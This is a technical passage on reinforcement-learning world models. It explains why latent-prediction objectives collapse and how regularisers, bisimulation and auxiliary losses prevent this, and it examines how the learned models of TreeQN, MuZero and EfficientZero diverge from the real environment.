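Training a model to predict its own next state favours a model that is too simple, because a model whose state is always the same can predict it perfectly. Training it to predict the world's next state favours one that is too detailed, because predicting the whole next picture requires storing details that no task needs. Predicting the next picture is a strictly stronger requirement. A code that suffices for it can also predict its own next value, since the model can encode the predicted picture, but a code that predicts its own next value may not hold enough information to predict the picture.

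The agent's goal can supply the missing lower limit, because a useful model must contain at least enough information to tell whether the agent is succeeding. With that requirement, predicting the model's own next state is no longer trivial. For example, the three-value code from the row gives cells 1, 2 and 3 the code 0. Moving right from cell 2 leaves the code at 0, but moving right from cell 3 changes it to 1. No transition model can predict both results from the same code and action, so the latent-prediction loss can't reach zero until the encoder separates cells 2 and 3.

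### A constant code predicts itself perfectly

Without such a requirement, latent prediction has a trivial solution. If the encoder gives every observation the same code c, and T(c, a) = c for every action a, the error is ‖c − c‖² = 0 on every step, even though the code contains no information about the world.

Training can also lower the loss just by shrinking the codes. Halving every code and adjusting T to match halves every error and cuts the squared loss to a quarter of its value, although the model predicts no better than before. Collapse can therefore be gradual. It can also be partial. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, where all inputs get nearly identical codes, from dimensional collapse, where the codes occupy only a few of the available dimensions.

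François-Lavet and Precup produced a collapse in a small labyrinth without rewards. They trained their agent, CRAR, on 5,000 random moves, with each state encoded as a two-dimensional code. When they removed the loss term that keeps codes apart, all the codes contracted toward a single point.

With an autoencoder loss in place of the missing term, a decoder had to reproduce the current picture from the code. The codes still nearly collapsed, though less dramatically. A sufficiently powerful decoder can magnify tiny differences between codes and redraw the picture from them. Reconstruction can thus preserve information and still leave the codes too close together to be of much use for planning.

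### Remedies for collapse

A stopped gradient treats the target E(o′) as fixed when the model computes its update, so training only moves the prediction toward the target. The constant code still has zero loss, so this remedy works by changing the path that training takes.

Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, use a linear model in which one can see why this helps. Let the matrix Φ hold one row of features per state, and let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states. The linear predictor F learns much faster than the encoder, so it is always at its best value for the current features. Up to a constant, the features then change according to

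dΦ/dt = (I − Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ) PΦFᵀ.

The bracket removes every part of the update that the existing features could already express. Multiplying by Φᵀ from the left therefore gives Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = 0, so ΦᵀΦ never changes. This matrix holds the lengths of the features and the overlaps between them, so features that start out independent can't shrink to zero or merge. *TD-JEPA* (2025) derives a non-collapse guarantee for a more complicated loss, whose target includes an estimate of the model's own later predictions. Its proof also replaces training steps with continuous time. Neither proof covers real training, which takes finite steps with nonlinear networks.

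Many systems also compute the target with a separate encoder whose weights slowly follow those of the main one. Balestriero and LeCun call the search for such safeguards a game of "Whac-A-Mole". They object that the usual methods need careful tuning, lack guarantees, or have losses that can reach their minimum while the codes are still degenerate.

**Entropy and variance terms.** Another remedy is to penalise the collapsed state directly. CRAR draws two random states s₁ and s₂ from memory and adds

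exp(−C‖E(s₁) − E(s₂)‖),

with C = 5. This term equals 1 when the two codes coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart. A further penalty keeps each coordinate between about −1 and 1, since otherwise the codes could spread out forever. Other methods require every coordinate to have a variance of 1 and no correlation with the others, which also rules out dimensional collapse. A designer who uses such a term is saying only that codes should differ, and not which differences matter.

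**SIGReg.** Balestriero and LeCun specify the whole distribution of the codes. Their regulariser, sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg), pushes the codes toward a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Testing a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects a batch of n codes u₁, …, uₙ onto random directions and tests each projection separately. For a direction v it computes

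φ(t) = (1/n) Σⱼ exp(i t v·uⱼ)

and penalises the weighted squared difference between φ(t) and e^(−t²/2), the value for a standard bell curve. If the projections match in every direction, the whole cloud has the right distribution. A constant code fails in every direction. The method therefore needs no stopped gradient or second encoder, and its cost grows only in proportion to the batch size and the number of dimensions.

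The argument for an even spread is that nobody knows in advance which tasks the representation will serve. Balestriero and LeCun prove that if the codes vary more in some directions than in others, a regularised linear probe will have a larger systematic error on at least one task than it would with an even spread. Das and Chaudhari (2026) reply in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that this result concerns the worst possible task, and that the structure of natural tasks can favour an uneven spread.

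They also found that SIGReg can miss dimensional collapse. They confined batches of 256 codes with 64 coordinates to a smaller subspace and then optimised the codes to score well. The test accepted every batch that filled only 48 dimensions, and 90% of those that filled only 32. The reason is sampling noise. For codes that fill r of d dimensions evenly, the variance along a random direction fluctuates with a variance of

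2(d − r) / (r(d + 2)),

which is about 0.010 for r = 48 and d = 64. Even a perfect batch of 256 codes shows fluctuations of about 2/256, or 0.008, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. Testing more directions doesn't help, but with a batch of 1,024 the noise falls to 0.002 and the test rejects the collapsed codes.

The problem also appeared in actual training, where the codes' effective dimension stayed well below the number of coordinates. Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on the lengths of the codes and the angles between them. On ImageNet, their version matched the accuracy of earlier LeJEPA-type models with 4.7 times fewer passes over the data.

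Even perfectly spread codes may not contain the right information. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) constructs codes whose overall distribution approaches the one SIGReg requires, while the context's code carries less and less information about the code it should predict. This is possible because SIGReg constrains the overall distribution of the codes, but not how one code depends on another. Well-spread codes can also omit an object needed for the task, as they do in some of the latent world models described later.

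### Recoding survives a perfect latent-prediction loss

Suppose that E and T predict perfectly, so T(E(o), a) = E(o′) on every step. Relabel the codes with an invertible map g, as in the recoding argument, and define a new transition model

T_g(x, a) = g(T(g⁻¹(x), a)).

The new model undoes the relabelling, predicts as before and relabels the result. Its prediction from the new code g(E(o)) is

T_g(g(E(o)), a) = g(T(E(o), a)) = g(E(o′)),

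which is exactly the new target. A perfect latent-prediction loss therefore can't by itself make coordinates readable.

Adding a constraint on the distribution of the codes narrows the choice, in some worlds to a rotation. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a world with N independent variables z, each of which follows a standard bell curve and changes according to

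z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and η is fresh noise. They prove that if the codes also follow the standard bell-shaped distribution, the average squared distance between successive codes is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and that only rotations or reflections of z reach this minimum.

The proof splits each coordinate of the code into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. From one step to the next, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic ρ² and the cubic ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes successive codes less alike, which raises the loss.

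Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables and additive noise, this guarantee holds only when the variables follow a bell curve. They tested this with images of a simulated two-jointed arm. When they sampled the joint angles from a bell curve, a linear function of the codes explained 95% of the variance in the angles. When the angles came from a trained agent's recorded movements, the match between the angles and the code never rose above 50%. The recorded movements broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most.

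The remaining rotation is harmless for some purposes. For example, a planner that scores states only by their distance from the goal will choose the same actions, because rotating all the codes doesn't change the distances between them. The rotation is harmful when someone wants to change or inspect one variable. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one coordinate mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife. No test of how the codes are distributed can detect this mixture, because a distribution with the same spread in every direction looks the same after any rotation.

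### Bisimulation and the no-collapse theorem

To prevent collapse and also choose which differences survive, a designer can add a second target. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, train the encoder on the sum

average of ‖T(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² + c × (error of P(E(o)) in predicting p(o)),

where p is any function of the observation, such as the reward, P is a small network that predicts it, and c is a weight. They use no stopped gradient or slow target encoder.

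Their theorem depends on bisimulation, a standard way of saying that two situations are equivalent for a purpose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes bisimilar states as behaviourally indistinguishable. In a deterministic environment, a bisimulation is an equivalence relation under which any two equivalent observations

1. have the same reward, and
2. lead to equivalent observations under every action.

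An environment can have several such relations. Yu and colleagues replace the reward with p and use the largest relation, which merges as many observations as the two conditions allow.

One can find it by listing the pairs that must stay apart. On the row of cells, with p as the reward, the first round separates cell 4 from the others because its reward differs. The second round separates cells 3 and 5 from the rest and from each other, because moving right takes cell 3 to cell 4 and moving left takes cell 5 there, while cells 1 and 2 can't reach it in one move. The last round separates cells 1 and 2, because moving right takes them to cells 2 and 3, which are already separate. All five cells end up distinct, although the reward has only two values. Wallpaper affects neither the reward nor the moves, so pictures that differ only in wallpaper remain equivalent.

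The theorem states that if both losses are zero for every observation and action in a deterministic environment, observations that aren't bisimilar in this sense get different codes. To see why, suppose that o₁ and o₂ have the same code, and write f(o, a) for the observation that follows o after action a. Perfect transitions give

E(f(o₁, a)) = T(E(o₁), a) = T(E(o₂), a) = E(f(o₂, a)),

so the next observations also share a code. The same step applies to every further action, so the codes stay equal after any sequence of actions. Since P predicts p perfectly, equal codes mean equal values of p. Two observations with the same code must therefore agree on p now and after every action sequence. If they disagree on p at any point, their codes must have differed from the start.

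Yu and colleagues also prove a version for finite data. It protects only pairs of observations that the recorded steps show to be different, based on the results of actions taken from both. If the data include no move to the right from cell 1, they contain no evidence that cells 1 and 2 differ, and the encoder may merge them. More data can add protected pairs but never remove any.

### Nine clusters from a two-valued reward

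Yu and colleagues tested the theorem on 64×64-pixel images containing zero to eight objects. One action adds an object and the other removes one. The objects' shape and colour stay fixed within an episode, while their positions change at random after every action. The reward is 1 when there are exactly four objects and 0 otherwise.

The theorem predicts at least nine distinct codes, one for each count. For example, zero objects and eight objects both earn nothing, but adding four objects leads to a reward when starting from zero and not when starting from eight. The experiment compared several ways of training the encoder.

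| Training signal for the encoder | Resulting codes |
|---|---|
| Reward loss alone | Rough groups of 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 objects |
| Transition loss alone | One compact cluster |
| Reward and transition loss | Nine clusters, one per count |
| Transition loss and a random function of the image | Codes spread out, but not by count |

Reward prediction trains the model to distinguish four objects from any other number. The transition loss then separates the remaining counts, because two counts need different representations if the same actions lead from them to states the model already distinguishes. The transition loss can't do this alone because it needs one distinction to start from.

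The researchers also trained a decoder, without letting it influence the encoder, to see what the code kept. When the auxiliary target was the reward, the decoder couldn't recover the objects' shapes, colours or positions. When it was the random function, whose value differs between almost all images, the decoder recovered the positions and some information about shape and colour.

Because the positions are random, the experiment does not quite meet the theorem's assumption that an observation and an action determine the next image. The number of objects still changes deterministically, which is enough for the theorem's prediction to hold. The randomness also helps to explain what the encoder dropped, since no model can predict the positions and a code that included them could never reach zero transition error. Shape and colour are perfectly predictable within an episode, so neither loss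 required the encoder to drop them.

Yu and colleagues chose a 69-layer encoder to encourage equivalent images to merge, but the merging was unstable. The encoder sometimes spread the compact clusters into large blobs, and the plots show the moments when the clusters were tightest. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that images with different counts have different codes but doesn't require images with the same count to share a code. The reward-only run also needed a much lower learning rate to converge, so the comparison wasn't perfectly matched.

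### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem assumes perfect training, and it only says that two codes differ, not by how much. Suppose T can stretch the distance between codes by at most a factor of L, and P can turn a distance into a difference in its output at most K times as large. If two observations first differ in p after k actions, by an amount δ, their codes must be at least

δ / (K × Lᵏ)

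apart. With L = 2, this minimum distance halves with every extra step before the difference shows. Once training leaves some error, distinctions that matter only in the distant future are easily lost. François-Lavet and Precup similarly observed that CRAR lost information mainly about states far in time from any reward.

The result also depends on the auxiliary target. If the reward is the same in every recorded step, all observations are bisimilar as far as the data show, and complete collapse satisfies both losses. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) addresses this problem for methods that match distances between codes to a bisimulation distance. When rewards are sparse, these distances can be zero and the representation collapses, so the method uses differences in predicted rewards instead. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) drops the reward term from its distance and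 compares only the transitions. It argues that rewards matter for transferring policies and estimating values but aren't fundamental to making a JEPA ignore irrelevant variation. Such a model needs other protection against collapse, and its loss does nothing to preserve differences that appear only in the reward.

The transition loss and the reward can also conflict. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) isolates features, such as the state of a traffic light, that the agent can't influence but needs for control. Bisimulation requires the code to keep such a feature, but self-prediction favours dropping it. If the light changes at random, encoding it can only increase the error in predicting the next code. The designer then has to weigh the two losses against each other, and the theorem no longer applies because they can't both be zero.

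The theorem doesn't guarantee that the code is readable either. Applying the relabelling g from the recoding argument leaves the transition loss at zero, and replacing P with P∘g⁻¹ keeps the auxiliary loss at zero too. In the counting task, the nine clusters could therefore lie in any order.

### When latent prediction beats reconstruction

Latent prediction needs many safeguards, which is a reason to consider reconstruction instead. Voelcker and colleagues compared the two in theory and in experiments, and found that which works better depends on whether the loss trains the encoder by itself or together with the main task's loss.

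Their theory again uses linear networks and a fixed policy. When the representation has only k features, latent prediction tends toward the leading k eigenvectors of P, which are the patterns over states that persist most strongly from one step to the next. Reconstruction finds the leading k singular vectors of P, which best approximate P as a whole. When nothing is known about the reward, the singular vectors are the best choice, so reconstruction should work better than latent prediction when each is used on its own.

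The prediction reverses when the encoder also learns to estimate expected returns. If the reward depends on a pattern outside the k that the encoder would learn from reconstruction alone, the two losses pull the same features toward different patterns, and the resulting compromise can't estimate the returns as well as possible. With latent prediction, a solution with perfect estimates can satisfy both losses at once. The proof shows that such a solution exists but not that training will find it.

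Voelcker and colleagues compared latent prediction with reconstruction on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 30 runs per condition. As an auxiliary loss alongside the main task, latent prediction did better than reconstruction in three of the five games. When only the prediction loss trained the encoder, reconstruction was clearly better, and latent prediction failed to learn any relevant features in several games. Seaquest, the game with the sparsest reward, was an exception. There, reconstruction matched latent prediction as an auxiliary loss and worked much better alone.

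Other predictions matched the experiments less well. In the linear theory, scrambling the observations with a fixed invertible matrix shouldn't change what latent prediction learns. In the games, a random scramble badly hurt every method, though latent prediction recovered more of its performance in two games. Latent prediction had a small advantage in some games when random noise was added to the images as a distraction. When two copies of another game played in the background instead, no method had a clear advantage and several runs learned nothing.

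A designer with a dense reward therefore has some reason to prefer latent prediction as an auxiliary loss, while a designer who trains the encoder without any reward has better reason to use reconstruction.

### Tying latent changes to actions

Neither choice settles which coordinate holds which variable. François-Lavet and Precup added an optional loss for this purpose to CRAR. The designer picks a direction v(a) for each action, and the loss is

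−cos(Δ(o, a), v(a)),

where Δ(o, a) is the change that the transition model predicts in the chosen coordinates, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The loss is lowest when the predicted change points exactly in the chosen direction.

On the row of cells, a designer could choose +1 for moving right and −1 for moving left. With a single coordinate, the cosine depends only on whether the code goes up or down. The scrambled code 3, 5, 1, 2, 4 scores poorly because moving right from cell 2 lowers it from 5 to 1. The intended code 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gets the best possible score, but so does 1, 2, 10, 11, 50, because the loss constrains the order of the cells but not the distances between them.

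In the labyrinth, François-Lavet and Precup made one action correspond to an increase in the first coordinate, and the resulting two-dimensional map followed that direction. They also used the loss in a game where a paddle moves left or right to catch a falling ball. They chose (1, 1) for one action and (−1, 1) for the other. The first coordinate then rose or fell depending on the action, and the second rose at every step, so it tracked time. Their evidence that the codes are readable consists of plots, and they did not measure how well a person could use the codes. The method requires the designer to know what each action should change, and it offers little help with variables that no action affects.

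Zheng and colleagues later proposed another way to separate coordinates, without using actions or labels. Their method starts from codes that are correct up to a rotation and searches for the rotation in which each observed variable depends on as few coordinates as possible. Suppose that an object's position affects one set of observed variables and its colour affects another. If a rotation mixes position and colour, each new coordinate affects both sets, so the variables depend on more coordinates than they need to.

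The sparsest rotation provably recovers the individual variables if no two of them affect exactly the same set of observed variables and their effects don't cancel in special ways. On rendered images, this rotation separated the variables as well as one fitted with the true labels. Standard methods that use only the codes left the variables almost as mixed as before. When two variables affected exactly the same observed variables, the sparsest rotation couldn't separate them, as the theory predicts.

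All these tests used simulated or rendered scenes, and the proof relies on the earlier result for variables with bell-shaped distributions. The method also does not determine the order or sign of the coordinates, so someone still has to find out which coordinate represents the cup's position.

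## Planning agents whose internal model does not match the world

Some agents plan by predicting the results of their actions. A transition model predicts the state each action would lead to, another component estimates how good that state is, and the agent takes the action with the best estimate. When the rules of the environment aren't given, designers can build this planning process into a neural network and train the whole network on reward. The network has parts named "next state", "reward" and "value", but training on reward alone can leave them computing something other than what their names describe, and the network can choose good actions without planning.

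### How TreeQN looks ahead

Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, built an early network of this kind. TreeQN estimates Q(o, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a after observation o and then plays as well as possible. DQN, a standard network for playing video games, computes these estimates directly from an encoding of the screen. TreeQN adds a look-ahead in between:

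1. The encoder turns the screen into a code z.
2. For each action a, a transition function predicts the next code zₐ. It first applies a change that all actions share, then one specific to a: z′ = z + tanh(Wz + b) and zₐ = z′ + tanh(Wₐz′).
3. A small network predicts the immediate reward R(z, a), and a linear function gives the value V(zₐ).
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat from every predicted code until the tree reaches its chosen depth. With three actions and two levels, the tree has 3 + 9 = 12 predicted codes.
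5. The estimates pass back up the tree. At the last level, Q(z, a) = R(z, a) + γV(zₐ). At higher levels, a soft maximum of the next level's Q-values replaces V.

The soft maximum is a weighted average that gives larger values more weight. For Q-values of 1 and 0 it gives 0.73, where an ordinary maximum gives 1. The soft maximum lets training adjust all the branches, whereas an ordinary maximum would let it adjust only the best one. Training compares the final Q-value of the action taken with the sum of the rewards that followed and an estimate of later rewards, and adjusts every part of the network together.

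The row of cells shows how the parts can be wrong even when the output is right. With γ = 0.9, cell 4 has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and cells 3 and 5 have value 9. For an agent in cell 2, the correct Q-value of moving right is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A one-level tree computes this as R + 0.9V, and the training loss depends only on the sum. The intended solution has R = 0 and V = 9, but R = 8.1 and V = 0 gives the same result. The "reward" part then computes the whole return directly from the current picture, and the predicted next state contributes nothing.

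Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that TreeQN can also be viewed as a model-free method, meaning one that learns which actions are good without modelling the environment. On this view, the tree is just a useful way to arrange the network's layers.

### TreeQN's two grounding losses

To tie the parts to the environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried two auxiliary losses. Starting from time t, let ẑₗ be the code that the tree predicts after the first l actions the agent really took, and r̂ₗ the predicted reward for the last of those actions. With reward grounding, the objective is

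task loss + ηᵣ Σₗ (r̂ₗ − rₜ₊ₗ₋₁)²,

and with state grounding it is

task loss + ηₛ Σₗ ‖ẑₗ − E(oₜ₊ₗ)‖².

Both sums also run over the recorded time steps. The second loss is a form of latent prediction.

In the example, reward grounding forces R to be 0, so V must be 9. But the codes for cells 3 and 5 both have value 9, so the model could still predict the code for cell 5 after a move right from cell 2. State grounding rules this out by comparing the predicted code with the encoding of cell 3. A deeper tree could also expose the error through rewards alone. Two moves right from cell 2 bring the agent to cell 4, where a third earns a reward of 1. A model that predicted cell 5 after the first move would still place the agent at the wall after the second, and would predict a reward of 0 for the third.

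The researchers tried a range of weights for both losses on the Atari game Seaquest. A moderate weight on the reward loss improved the score, but the state loss did not help. From then on, they set the reward loss weight ηᵣ to 1 and the state loss weight ηₛ to 0. In informal experiments, training a decoder to reproduce the screen from the predicted codes didn't work well either.

They suggest that the auxiliary and main objectives may be mismatched. Predicted rewards are part of the Q-value, and real rewards are part of its training target, so learning to predict rewards directly helps with the main task. Matching latent states might help the encoder, but it doesn't teach the network any part of that target. The search covered only one game, so it is weak evidence against state grounding in general. To avoid this problem, they also suggest training the transition model first and then fine-tuning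 it inside the tree.

TreeQN beat DQN in eight of nine Atari games. On Seaquest, it scored 9,302 points with one tree level and 8,241 with two, compared with 3,465 for DQN and less than 4,000 for wider and deeper versions. A second level made little difference in most games, which suggests that the main benefit came from splitting the return into an immediate reward and a later value. Looking further ahead helped more clearly in a box-pushing task, where trees with two or three levels learned faster and reached higher scores than trees with one.

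Farquhar and colleagues inspected the trees and found that the agents often did not follow the highest-scoring branches. Some of this could be sensible replanning, because the agent can look one step further ahead after each step. But the researchers had found no way to ground the transition model strongly without losing performance, and concluded that the trees were of limited use for interpreting the agent.

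### The case for a model that predicts only value

It is not obvious that the internal model should match the world at all. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* argues that an agent with limited capacity should use it on what affects its plans. Given a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, define

B_π v(s) = average of r(s, a) + γv(s′),

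where the average is over the policy's actions and the resulting next states. A learned model produces its own version, B̃_π v. The value-equivalence loss is

Σ_π Σᵥ ‖B_π v − B̃_π v‖,

summed over the policies and functions the planner will use.

On the row of cells, a full table of transition probabilities has 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 free numbers. If the loss covers the policies "always left", "always stay" and "always right", a bound from the paper implies that matching B_π v for k linearly independent functions v leaves at most 15 × (5 − k) of these numbers free. With three functions, at most 30 are free, and with five, the model must be exact.

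Conventional model learning instead fits the observed transitions as closely as possible. The paper proves that this can miss a model that would predict the relevant values perfectly, even when the learner could represent that model. A model with too little capacity must make some errors, and the conventional loss doesn't account for which errors matter for planning. Agents planned better with models trained on the value-equivalence loss in a four-room maze, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task. The advantage was largest for the models with the least capacity.

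The model matches the world only for the policies and functions in the loss, and for what follows from them. If the planner later evaluates a different kind of behaviour, the model may predict its value badly.

### MuZero's three-part loss

MuZero, the agent presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), applies this idea on a large scale. It matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi while searching with a learned transition model instead of the real rules of the game, which AlphaZero uses.

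MuZero has three networks. An encoder E turns recent observations into a code ẑ₀, a dynamics network predicts the next code and the reward for each action, and a prediction network reads a value and a policy from any code. During training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes only its start, and applies the recorded actions inside the model for K steps. The loss is

Σₖ [reward error + value error + policy error],

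with k running over the starting code and the K predicted ones, plus a small penalty on large weights. There is no reward error at k = 0, because no action has been taken yet. The targets come from play and from MuZero's own searches:

| Prediction | Target |
|---|---|
| Reward | The reward the agent actually received |
| Value | The final result in board games; elsewhere, the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows |
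| Policy | How often the search tried each action |

MuZero learns the dynamics only by predicting future costs, values and actions. None of its loss terms compares a predicted encoding with the encoding of the observation that actually followed. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) lists this implicit learning of the dynamics as a defining feature of MuZero.

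The three targets give the network more to learn from than TreeQN's Q-value does. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggests that covering many policies and many functions may explain MuZero's stronger performance. But the three targets still leave the latent state largely unconstrained. The recoding argument also applies between the encoder and the dynamics network, which can use different codes for the same situation, provided that the prediction network can decode both.

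### MuZero's model is accurate mainly for familiar behaviour

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how well MuZero's model predicts value. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, and on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions from a given state, the value error is

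|Σₖ γᵏrₖ − Σₖ γᵏr̂ₖ|,

where rₖ are the true rewards and r̂ₖ the rewards the model predicts, with k running from 0 to h − 1. This tests the dynamics and reward predictions separately from MuZero's value network. To evaluate a policy, the researchers averaged the difference between the two sums over the action sequences that the policy would produce.

The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew with the number of steps, even for the policy that had gathered the training data. They grew within the training horizons, which were 10 steps for the first two tasks and 5 for Breakout. In theory, a simplified form of MuZero's loss bounds a value-equivalence loss, but the trained models weren't value equivalent even for the policy that gathered their data.

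He and colleagues ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two tasks, by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three environments, the less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. The researchers also used models from early in training to evaluate policies that the same agents learned later. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the early models made large errors on these better policies. This limits what planning can achieve, since searching longer won't find a good strategy if the model assigns it the wrong value.

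### How the policy prior hides the weakness

MuZero's search doesn't treat all actions equally. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulated sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. At each code z in the tree, it tries the action with the highest

Q(z, a) + c × p(a | z) × √N(z) / (1 + N(z, a)),

where N(z, a) counts how often the search has already tried action a, N(z) is the total for all actions, and c is a weight that changes slowly during the search. The policy prior p(a | z) comes from the prediction network. If two actions are untried, one with a prior of 0.90 gets 90 times the exploration bonus of one with a prior of 0.01.

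To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random simulated play inside the model. They then compared searches that used the learned policy prior with searches that gave every action the same prior. Without the learned prior, planning with MuZero's model partly worked in Cart Pole, but much less well than planning with the true rules. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

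Enough planning with the prior improved on the prior's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but much less than planning with the true rules did. In Breakout, planning with the prior didn't improve on the prior's choices at all.

The prior speeds up any search, but here it also seems to keep the search where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, He and colleagues found that searches with the prior stayed closer to the agent's usual behaviour and produced smaller value errors than searches without it. In normal use, the prior can therefore hide how inaccurate the model is elsewhere.

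These experiments are harsher than normal play, in which MuZero's value network evaluates the ends of its simulated sequences. The complete MuZero agent did substantially better than its policy prior alone throughout training. He and colleagues suspect that much of the model's benefit comes from giving the agent a richer way to compute values and policies. Farquhar and colleagues describe TreeQN without grounding in a similar way.

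### Two codes for the same situation

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked at the latent states directly. They trained MuZero on MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car's position and velocity fully describe the state, and the latent state had four or eight coordinates, so the researchers could project it onto three dimensions and plot it.

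The encoder had recovered much of the true state without any training on position or velocity. It had also stretched the state space, so that states the car could quickly move between lay close together. A plot of a successful run showed two paths through the latent space. One came from encoding every real observation, and the other from encoding only the first and letting the dynamics network predict the rest. Both represented the same sequence of events, but the predicted path went through a completely different region. This happened repeatedly across experiments.

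The agents solved the task despite the mismatch. In a blindfold test, they received real observations only at intervals and relied on their model in between. All of them still solved MountainCar with an observation every 10 steps, although they had been trained on only three-step predictions. A predicted code can therefore be far from the encoder's code and still lead to the right action. But De Vries and colleagues argue that the mismatch wastes an opportunity to generalise, because what the network learns about one set of codes may not carry over to the other.

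In tests, two auxiliary losses brought the codes closer together. One was a latent-prediction loss like TreeQN's state grounding, known in this line of work as a consistency loss, with the gradient stopped through the encoder's later outputs. The other was a reconstruction loss on the predicted codes. The consistency loss had the stronger effect.

Neither loss clearly helped on Cart Pole, where the ordinary MuZero agents learned to balance the pole reliably in about 75% of runs, while an agent given the true rules did so in every run. On MountainCar, both losses made learning faster, especially the consistency loss, but all versions eventually reached the same performance. One proposed explanation is that the two tasks give rewards differently. Cart Pole gives a reward at every step, which quickly shapes the latent space, while MountainCar gives the agent little to learn from until it first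 reaches the goal.

One agent with the consistency loss and a four-dimensional latent state still solved MountainCar with 200 steps between observations, the maximum length of an episode. This result comes from a single run, so it may not be typical.

### EfficientZero's consistency loss

EfficientZero, a 2021 version of MuZero designed to learn Atari games from limited data, uses a consistency loss. It passes the predicted code and the encoding of the real later observation through small additional networks and trains the outputs to point in the same direction, with the gradient stopped on the target side. Other MuZero-style agents use the simpler squared error and also stop the gradient on the target side.

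Such a loss teaches the model about transitions before the agent has good value estimates. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found that without it their agents could not get beyond trivial performance on simulated humanoid tasks. This result differs greatly from TreeQN's on Seaquest, but the agents and tasks also differ, so the comparison doesn't show which factor matters. One difference is that TreeQN's state loss, as written, has no stopped gradient to guard against collapse.

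Consistency can conflict with predicting value when the environment is random. Suppose the agent on the row had a "jump" action that landed it in cell 3 or cell 5 with equal probability. With the intended code, the single prediction that minimises the squared consistency error is 4, the average of 3 and 5. But 4 is the code for the rewarded cell, worth 10, while the jump leads to cells worth 9. A model trained only to predict value could output the code 3 every time, which would always give the right value even though the agent lands in cell 5 half the time.

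The two goals are compatible in general only if the value is a linear function of the code plus a constant. Then the value of the average code equals the average of the values. TreeQN's value function has this form, so the conflict can't arise at the last level of its tree, but it still can through the nonlinear reward predictor and transition function.

Voelcker and colleagues also prove that, under continuity assumptions, a deterministic model can always predict the correct average value one step ahead in a random environment, though the state it predicts may never occur. If the model instead samples random next states, MuZero's loss can be lower for a wrong model than for the correct one. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. A correct model samples from the same two values, so its sample differs from the real outcome half the time. Its average squared error is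 therefore 50, while a model that always predicts a state worth 5 has an error of 25. The extra 25 is the variance of the correct model's own samples.

Subtracting an estimate of this variance corrects the loss for training the model. In tests on simulated robots, the correction clearly improved MuZero-style training on humanoid tasks but made less difference on robot dog tasks. Even with a perfect random model, the same loss can still produce wrong values for individual states, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the value function with a separate loss that uses real states.

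### Decoding the latent states of game-playing agents

De Vries and colleagues studied very small tasks. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games with the objective

MuZero loss + λ_d × reconstruction loss + λ_c × consistency loss.

The consistency loss was the one from EfficientZero. Their main board-game agents used only reconstruction (λ_d = 1, λ_c = 0), while the Atari agents used both losses (λ_d = 25, λ_c = 1). Without reconstruction, the scores were broadly similar:

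| Game | With reconstruction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go (Elo rating) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (points) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (points) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (points) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The gain in Go is weak evidence that the losses improve play, because the rating moved between 919 and 1,131 without a clear trend when the researchers varied the two weights. In Breakout, the consistency loss made the pictures decoded from the latent state much clearer, but the score again showed no clear trend.

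The decoded predictions deteriorate as the model looks further ahead. All the agents had trained on five-step predictions. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for a few steps and blurry after 20, but they still followed the real course of play over whole games. In the Atari games, the decoded images followed the real game only when the model started from a real observation five steps earlier. Over longer predictions, the images degraded badly, and small moving objects such as the ball in Pong became blurred. Some Atari errors were present before any prediction, since the decoder couldn't show the ball in Breakout even from the encoding of the current screen.

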